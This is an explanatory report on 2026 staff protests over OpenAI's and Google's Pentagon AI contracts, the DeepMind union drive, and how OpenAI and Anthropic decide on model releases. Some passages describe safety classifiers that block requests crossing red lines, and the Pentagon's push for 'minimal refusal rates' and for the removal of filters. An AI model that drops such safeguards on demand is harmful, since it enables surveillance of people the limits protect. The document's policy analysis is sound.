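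The organisers said they didn't belong to any AI company or political group. They verified that signatories were current employees but let them stay anonymous. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, about half of the signatories had given their names by the time the letter had 450 signatures. The figures for 28 February come from a blog post, mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

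| Date | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | more than 160 | more than 40 |
| 27 February | almost 400 | more than 50 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 |

The combined total of signatories later reached almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signatories on 28 February made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's. By comparison, about 5% of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven petition, and in 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. The 2026 signatories didn't say what they would do if their leaders ignored them.

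Worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a separate statement on 27 February, which they described as their first together. *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, lists the Alphabet Workers Union and No Tech for Apartheid among the signatories. Bloomberg Government reported that the groups asked their employers to refuse if the companies "or the frontier labs they invest in" made further Pentagon contracts. The request therefore covered companies that finance and host AI models as well as those that build them. Futurism wrote that the coalition represented more than 700,000 workers. That figure is the number of workers the organisations represent, not the number who signed, and it probably includes many members of the Communications Workers of America who have nothing to do with AI.

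On 9 March, after Anthropic had sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked to file an amicus brief, a set of arguments to the court from people outside the lawsuit. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI, as quoted in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They signed in a personal capacity, according to *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

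Dean's signature gave the brief prestige, but it doesn't show that staff could constrain their employers, because management largely agreed with them about the supply-chain designation. Sam Altman had already called it a very bad decision. Trade groups representing Google, Apple and others also urged President Trump to reconsider it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). The companies could easily cooperate on this because the government might use the same power against any of them. Refusing the Pentagon's terms together was much harder, since each company could win business by accepting them.

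### OpenAI's deal

On 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That day, within hours of the government announcing it would punish Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to do so earlier in the week, so the Pentagon would have had another supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

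OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said its red lines still applied: no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

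OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by technical means. Its models would run only in data centres, not on devices such as drones. The company would control the safety software around them, including classifiers that check requests and can block any that cross a red line. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also work with the government. Anthropic had been unable to see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so OpenAI's arrangement could in principle catch violations that Anthropic would have missed.

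Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, advised its staff to assume that the company had given in and was pretending otherwise, according to an article from The Verge reposted by techyes.

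Customers protested too. Some urged others to delete ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. On the night of Saturday 28 February, Altman answered questions on X and admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. He said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry.

Much of the criticism concerned data that the government can buy. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said during the same session, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". She maintained that the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Critics worried that the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to analyse such data in bulk, something Anthropic had refused to allow.

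On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees in an internal message that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new contract language. He then shared the message on X. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. The two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it.

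Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI from Meta in 2024 to work on robotics and hardware, resigned later that week. She supported a role for AI in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Some reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI corrected this, telling The Decoder that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the division (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). The company responded to her resignation by restating its red lines.

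### What the amendment changed

| Subject | Original wording | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "all lawful purposes" | No published change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their "private information" | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance" |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover "commercially acquired" personal information |
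| Intelligence agencies | Must follow the listed laws and directives | OpenAI says the NSA and similar agencies need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No published change |

The original ban on "unconstrained" monitoring could have allowed monitoring under even a weak constraint. It was also unclear whether "private information" included records that anyone could buy. The amendment dealt with both problems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, said the amendment significantly improved the surveillance terms but did nothing about autonomous weapons.

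Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, was more sceptical in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She focused on the word "intentionally". For example, an analyst might ask a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts using purchased location data from a million Americans' phones. The results could include detailed profiles of people who had done nothing wrong, but the Pentagon might argue that it had not intentionally surveilled them.

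Tillipman also questioned the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". She read it as tying the ban to existing legal authorities, which the government interprets for itself. If she is right, the clause might add little protection against legal surveillance that many employees would consider wrong. The sentence about purchased data is similarly weak, because it records what the Pentagon "understands" the ban to mean and doesn't directly prohibit anything.

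OpenAI claimed that the contract locked in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't change them later to weaken the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues instead that American courts would take "lawful purposes" to mean whatever the law allows when the Pentagon uses the system. Bullock thought the original contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but not to its current policies on weapons. He cautioned that nobody could judge the limits properly without the full contract, which OpenAI said it couldn't publish because the work was classified.

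OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon may have used a more flexible kind of agreement, in which case OpenAI's rights depend on clauses it hasn't published. Either way, ending the contract wouldn't undo surveillance that had already happened.

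The safety software might therefore protect people better than the contract, since it can block a request immediately. But it's unclear what happens if it blocks a lawful request. In January, Hegseth had also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, later revealed that the Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The company said the phrase wasn't in the final version of the $200 million contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

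Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. This could have let employees check management's claims without making classified terms public, but it would not have given them a say in how the Pentagon used the models. At a staff meeting that week, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions".

### How much staff pressure explains

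The joint letter failed in its main aim, since OpenAI accepted the contract while employees were still signing. Later changes to the terms went beyond clarification. On Saturday Mulligan had said the company couldn't protect against government purchases of data, but on Monday it announced a restriction on using such data for surveillance. Objections evidently made a difference, but it is unclear whose, because staff, customers and outside lawyers were all objecting at once.

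Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including the employees' letter and the customer boycott. Altman had reason to worry about staff in particular. He explained the amendment to them before posting the message publicly, and Kahn thought some of the executives' posts over the weekend were meant to reassure them. Employees also made the outside criticism more damaging. It was worse for OpenAI when one of its own safety researchers said the safeguards were weak than when a customer might suspect it.

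The order of events suggests that customers mattered more than employees. OpenAI signed the deal knowing that some employees objected, and sought changes only after customers had begun to leave and lawyers had examined the published text. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI would have given up far more by refusing the contract than by amending it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the Pentagon evidently didn't regard it as a large concession. Employees' objections may therefore have been enough to change the wording, even though they didn't stop the deal.

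OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms but left the weapons clause unchanged, which also fits customer pressure slightly better than employee pressure. American users had an obvious personal interest in limits on domestic surveillance, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2021 objected most strongly to autonomous weapons. However, the joint letter had asked for both limits, and the Pentagon may have been less willing to negotiate over weapons.

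Anthropic's refusal probably helped too. After losing one leading supplier, the Pentagon had more reason to keep OpenAI satisfied, so OpenAI's employees may have benefited from a rival company's decision that they did not control.

On this evidence, staff pressure probably contributed to the amendment, but the boycott and the legal criticism might have been enough without it. Kalinowski's resignation can't have caused the amendment because she left afterwards. Internal messages from that weekend might settle the question by showing, for example, whether Altman approached Michael after a warning about resignations or after a report on cancelled subscriptions.

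OpenAI has kept the red lines, at least in its public statements. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the company repeated all three in a statement of principles on 8 July. Meanwhile, the company has strengthened its ties to the military. Mint's *Why Sam Altman Needs An Ex-US Army Secretary At OpenAI* reported that it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, as a national security adviser.

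### How the other suppliers responded

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. In principle, common terms can ease the coordination problem, because no company can win a contract by accepting weaker limits than its rivals. But common terms protect the public only if the limits are strong. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

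Altman saw the danger of companies undercutting one another. He told staff that at least one company, presumably xAI, would always be willing to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, blamed the companies. He told Nolan that they could have "closed ranks" behind Anthropic but had let the administration play them off against one another.

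Fortune (2026) reported that by early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's. Each new agreement made refusal less effective at limiting military AI and riskier for any company that refused alone. Google's managers could now tell employees who opposed a classified contract that almost all of the company's competitors had already signed one.

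## Indispensable individuals and unions: Google's classified contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Before the company signed, a DeepMind research scientist named Alex Turner tried to get one of Google's most valuable employees to threaten to leave. After it signed, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise a union.

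The two campaigns relied on different kinds of power. Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it needed to keep the few people who led its most important projects. A union relies on numbers, because the company might be able to replace any one member but not all of them at once.

Turner also thought a group of senior people would be easy to break up. Google could offer some of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and the rest might then give up. Suppose a plan needs five researchers to hold firm, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold firm is only 33%, compared with 80% for a plan that needs just one. A union with 1,200 members could lose 100 of them and still stop most of its members' work, though recruiting that many might take months or years.

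### What became of the promises of 2014

DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out military work before they joined Google. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that under the 2014 sale agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The founders were the obvious people to hold Google to that promise, but the sale had made them Google employees. Researchers who joined later because of the promise had no clear right to enforce it.

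Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted "trustless" safeguards, which would work even if nobody trusted the people in charge. After Google refused to make DeepMind semi-independent, he decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up.

In 2018 Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google published a ban on weapons work that year, after the protests over Project Maven. Hassabis helped announce the removal of the ban in February 2025, but later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles".

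The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reports that he defended the new policy by saying the world had changed since 2014. Several companies now had leading AI models, and he thought American technology companies had a duty to help defend the country. The first point matters because DeepMind might have kept some technology from armed forces in 2014 by refusing to supply it, but by 2026 they could buy something similar elsewhere. That doesn't explain why a researcher who joined because of the promise should be willing to do the work herself.

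### Turner's campaign

Most of what is known about the internal campaign comes from Turner, who ran much of it and criticises several of the people he describes. His account begins in January 2026, when immigration agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis. Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), DeepMind (Hassabis) and Google Cloud (Thomas Kurian). Turner did, and says none of them replied.

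By late February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, and Turner feared Google would accept the same terms. He posted about this in a DeepMind discussion channel, then privately contacted people who had reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 staff at DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition. They addressed it to Dean, not to Pichai. Turner wanted Dean to know he would have support if he opposed a deal.

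Dean had already posted on X that mass surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment and that he still stood by the 2018 pledge. In March he signed the amicus brief supporting Anthropic, at Turner's request. According to press reports that month, quoted by Turner, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the signatures on the brief added to their doubts. If so, the staff had made Google a less attractive supplier, even though its managers wanted the work. The Pentagon signed with Google in April, so any effect lasted a few weeks at most.

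Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March. He hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay at Google if it accepted an "any lawful use" clause. Turner thought the 2018 pledge already committed Dean to leaving in that case. He had also written a 25-page proposal so Dean would have something specific to ask for if Pichai offered to negotiate.

The proposal included contract terms that barred autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would examine contracts. It could delay a deal by up to ten days but not block it, since its role was only to advise Dean and Pichai. If they overruled it, all of Google's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report.

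Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't say what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their junior colleagues reviewed it and seemed keen, but said a response would take months. Turner says the senior staff never responded. Meanwhile, managers kept assuring him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign.

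Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to leave, because such a threat would have won at least some binding limits. This inference is weak because Dean could have made the threat and failed, or Google could have asked for limits that the Pentagon rejected. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so Dean would have had to persuade Google to give up the contract and risk being punished as Anthropic was.

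If Turner is right, nobody tested his idea, and the case shows only that someone with great power may choose not to use it. Even someone as valuable as Dean can't threaten to resign over every decision, and he may have thought he would do more good by staying.

Dean did leave in August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that news of his departure broke minutes after Hassabis told staff he was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence connected it to the Pentagon contract. Google had signed the contract more than three months earlier, so Dean could no longer threaten to leave if it signed.

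Other departures that summer support Turner's belief that a few researchers mattered enormously to Google. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, another leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving for several reasons, including frustration at falling behind in the AI race and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay. These offers are little evidence of whether it would give up a government customer to keep staff, since that is harder than matching a pay offer.

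### The letter and the contract

On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't otherwise be sure of preventing harmful uses, because it might not know about them or be able to stop them. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong line to draw.

DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. The Irish Times reported that two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud division. It also reported that more than 18 senior people had signed, including vice-presidents. About two-thirds of the signatories gave their names. One organiser claimed there was "almost total consensus" at DeepMind against the programme. Two-fifths of the 560 signatories is about 225 people, so if he was right, most of the DeepMind staff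 who opposed the programme had not signed.

News of the contract broke that same day. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group and says Google never announced the deal internally. By 5 May the letter had more than 600 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). A DeepMind researcher had told Nolan the day before that the number was around 1,000, but in August Nolan put it at more than 580. Even 1,000 signatories would have been about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce. The researcher also said many colleagues didn't know about the contract or the letter, which partly explains the low number.

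The agreement states that Gemini "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had also examined OpenAI's contract, thought Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government request.

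If Bullock is right, the Pentagon can require Google to change a safety filter that, for example, stops an analyst from using Gemini to profile thousands of Americans from location records the government has bought legally. He found no similar requirement in the published parts of OpenAI's contract, which also seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI's unpublished terms might undermine that guarantee.

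Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. Besides pointing to its rivals' contracts, it could argue that refusing might expose it to serious legal and business risks. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that Google says it weighs the benefits of its work against the risks before signing government contracts, and that it believes AI should have appropriate human oversight.

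Turner's main reply was that Google couldn't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it would never learn about. He did credit Google for one decision, to stop bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Such a review can work when the customer describes a particular product in advance, but under an "any lawful purpose" contract, the Pentagon can find new uses for Gemini without asking Google again.

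### The people who resigned

Turner left on 9 June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he was ashamed to be associated with the company. Reports published by August do not mention Kirsch resigning.

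Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked since 2023 on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected to both the Pentagon contract and Google's work for the Israeli military. The day after the contract became public in April, she stopped working by using sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal sick-out.

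Liguori spent her last year at DeepMind organising colleagues. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reported that in February she helped to arrange a demonstration outside the company's office. She came to believe that petitions weren't enough, and said, "We should have gone on strike this year." Her resignation publicised the cause, but it also removed an experienced organiser from the office where the union was trying to recruit.

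These resignations do not seem to have changed the contract. Turner had predicted that ordinary departures would have little effect, and his own is consistent with that. The employees also left over several months and from different parts of Google, so managers never faced a group threatening to leave on the same day.

### The union drive in London

Employees had begun discussing a union after Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, and the Pentagon contract led them to seek formal recognition. In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, two British trade unions, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff connected with DeepMind's London office. The CWU said 98% of its members there had voted for the request.

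This vote did not create a recognised union. Only existing CWU members voted, so the result doesn't show how many of the 1,000 wanted union recognition. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that "there has been no vote to unionise".

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* listed the employees' demands:

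- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of Google's promise not to make AI for weapons or surveillance;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- an individual right to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

The right to refuse would have been useful to the Google engineers who objected to building a security feature for the Pentagon in 2018, because they could see which task served the military. It is less useful to someone who works on Gemini. If she makes the model better at writing software, the improvement may reach schools, banks and the Pentagon, and she can't withhold her work from the Pentagon without withholding it from everyone else.

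"Research strikes", in which staff would hold back only major improvements, would partly address this problem because existing customers could keep using Gemini. Managers would also struggle to prove that a researcher was holding back a good idea. But a slow month in research often looks the same whether people are protesting or stuck, so participants would have to announce the strike to put pressure on Google. That would make them easier to identify and punish.

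### How statutory recognition works

In Britain, an employer can recognise a union voluntarily, or the union can use a legal procedure to force recognition. Acas, a public conciliation service, can help the two sides reach an agreement. The Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, decides disputed cases.

1. The union writes to the employer and identifies the workers it wants to represent, known as the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to respond.
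2. If the employer rejects the request but offers to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days for talks, which they can extend by agreement.
3. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the committee, which decides whether to accept the application. Its tests include whether enough of the workers already belong to the union.
4. The employer and the union agree on the bargaining unit, or the committee decides it for them. If the unit has changed since the application, the committee checks that the application is still valid.
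5. The committee can grant recognition without a vote if most of the workers are union members. Otherwise, or if it thinks a vote is needed anyway, it arranges a secret ballot.
6. If the union wins recognition, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and holidays. The committee can impose a procedure for the negotiations but doesn't set the pay.

Google rejected voluntary union recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union called the talks a "historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Nolan reported in August that the two sides had already clashed over which staff belonged in the bargaining unit.

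That argument could decide the result. Suppose 450 of 800 researchers support the union, but only 50 of 400 other staff do. If everyone votes, the union wins with 56% in a unit of only researchers but loses with 42% in a combined unit.

The limits of step six also apply to the fourth demand, a right to refuse. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that management was arguing staff could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over contracts or technologies. Google is largely right about the legal minimum. Even Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* names only pay, hours and holidays as subjects for bargaining.

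Google is free to negotiate over other subjects. The union could, for example, offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics body. But Google could legally reject the offer, and the union would then need another way to pressure the company.

### The position in December

By early December, no committee decision on DeepMind had been reported. In May, LBC expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot by the end of the year. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote, without giving a date, that DeepMind staff would vote "soon" on a union for 1,200 people, and that the union would win if more of them voted yes than no.

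The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) could be confused with the DeepMind request because the names are almost the same. It concerns an application by Unite and the CWU to represent workers at Google UK. The committee published it on 21 November 2025, nearly six months before that request, so the application can't have followed the 2026 talks.

If the unions need the Central Arbitration Committee, a vote may still be months away. The committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) on a Scottish employer, AMG Scot, came 11 weeks after two unions applied. In another case, a union applied in early May to represent staff at Telent Technology Services. The committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) shows that it was still checking the application on 30 July, after the parties had agreed on the bargaining unit. Google and the unions could avoid much of this delay by agreeing to hold their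 own ballot.

Winning the ballot is also far from certain. At Rockstar Games, management and union representatives negotiated for four months before agreeing to a vote among its British staff. The staff then rejected recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a 93.2% turnout, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). We can't predict DeepMind's result from this vote, because the Rockstar campaign wasn't about military contracts, but it shows how far the views of committed union members can differ from those of the whole workforce.

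Google has meanwhile reached an agreement with another union, Prospect. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reported that Prospect would be able to speak to Google's British employees about joining. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. It does not give Prospect the right to negotiate on anyone's behalf.

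### Could staff strike over Google's customers?

British workers can strike without a recognised union, so DeepMind's staff needn't wait for the committee. But a union that calls a strike needs legal protection, or the employer could sue it for the losses. The strike is protected only if it concerns a "trade dispute" between workers and their own employer. The dispute must be wholly or mainly about employment matters, such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or assigned duties.

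A strike called only to make Google stop supplying the Pentagon would probably fail this test. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union planned to stop the BBC from broadcasting a football final to South Africa, to protest apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse to work on such broadcasts.

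DeepMind's staff are asking for something very similar. A strike over the right to refuse military projects would have a better chance of being lawful than one over the Pentagon contract, because it would concern the strikers' own duties. But in a later case, *Universe Tankships*, the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn an unrelated grievance into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term about it. Google's lawyers could argue that the right to refuse was a pretext, since the employees' first demand was an end to military use by Israel and the United States.

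The union would also have to ballot its members and warn Google in advance. Unions have had to give 10 days' notice since February 2026, and a successful ballot now allows action for 12 months, according to MediaNews' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*, a Polish report on a dispute at the BBC. Unions ask members separately about strikes and "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime. A research strike might count as the latter, but the employer may reject partial work and withhold pay.

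Ten days is enough time for Google to move some work abroad. A London union could not call a strike among Gemini staff in California. The executive who took over DeepMind's daily operations in August is also based there. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to California, though Google denied it. If the engineers are right, the London staff may lose influence before their union is recognized.

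The organisers have reasons for confidence too. Liguori told Steinhorn, much as Belfield had argued in 2020, that companies can't afford strikes when their systems need continuous maintenance. Employees also said DeepMind worried about losing researchers and had avoided layoffs for years. These are the views of union supporters, and nobody has tested them with a strike. A short strike might do little harm to a model that is already running, but one that delayed the next version could cost Google far more.

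### 2018 and 2026 compared

Google's employees had less power over the 2026 contract than over Maven for several reasons, and it is unclear which mattered most. Far fewer of them signed a letter, and the company had more to lose by refusing. In 2018, Google could leave Maven without a government penalty, whereas in 2026 its managers had just seen the government penalize Anthropic. The work had also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt Google's technology to drone video, so staff could refuse to do that work, but the 2026 contract was for a general-purpose model they had already built.

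| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Analysis of drone footage | Any lawful purpose |
| Staff signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 by early May; one employee said about 1,000 |
| Share of workforce | About 5% of full-time staff | About 0.3% to 0.5% of Alphabet |
| Known resignations over the contract | About a dozen | At least three |
| Refusal to do work | Nine engineers refused to build a security feature | Liguori stopped work briefly; staff discussed research strikes |
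| Union | No recognised union | DeepMind staff sought recognition |
| Rival suppliers | Amazon and Microsoft already did military work | Most leading AI companies accepted similar terms |
| Government penalty for refusing | None known | Anthropic's treatment made one plausible |
| Google's weapons policy | New ban on weapons work | No return of the ban removed in 2025 |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | No reported change by early December |

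## Decisions to release or pause models: assigned authority compared with protest

The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract had no official part in the decision, but AI companies employ some staff to look for reasons not to release a model. Safety testers measure what the model can do, review boards advise on whether it is safe enough, and a company may name an officer to oversee its safety policy. These people have assigned authority, meaning that holding up a release can be part of their job. An engineer on another team who thinks the model is dangerous can only protest, by arguing, signing a letter or leaving.

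A tester with assigned authority can delay a launch without making threats if the company can't launch until she finishes her report. But her power depends on the details of the procedure, because managers choose who does her job and how long she has, and they may be free to reject her advice.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models whose abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or improving AI itself could lead to severe harm. Under the version of April 2025, a release goes through five steps:

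1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate the most that a determined criminal could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, decides whether the model has reached a threshold. A "High" model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could open up a new route. The group can also ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
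3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

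The advisory group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve for one year at a time. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a 2025 article, reports that OpenAI did not identify the members when it published the framework.

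A chief executive who released a model against the group's advice would still leave evidence that staff and directors could use against him. OpenAI keeps a record of its reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. Ordinary employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, but they have no vote.

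OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until further safeguards have reduced that risk. This sounds stricter than the earlier framework, but the chief executive still judges what is acceptable, because the new document refers readers to the earlier one for the details of who decides.

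Management can also reorganise the staff who check models. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI announced the same month that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on that document, says OpenAI now wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases.

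The board's committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases, has the most independent power, but no current researcher sits on it. It has one former researcher, Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 text, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Staff could anonymously report breaches to that officer.

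Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models and explain why it is going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how these reports separate overall risk from marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to what others have already created. If three rivals already sell models that could help a criminal attack a power grid, a fourth such model might add little danger, even if the total is far too high. Anthropic can use that argument to justify a release only if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both approve. Managers have more freedom over other releases, which don't need this approval.

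The trustees have gained some power since. From April, they could request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needed their approval for its choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). Employees also have new ways to report breaches and can now ask informally whether something might be one. These changes don't help an employee who thinks the company is following its policy but the policy is too weak.

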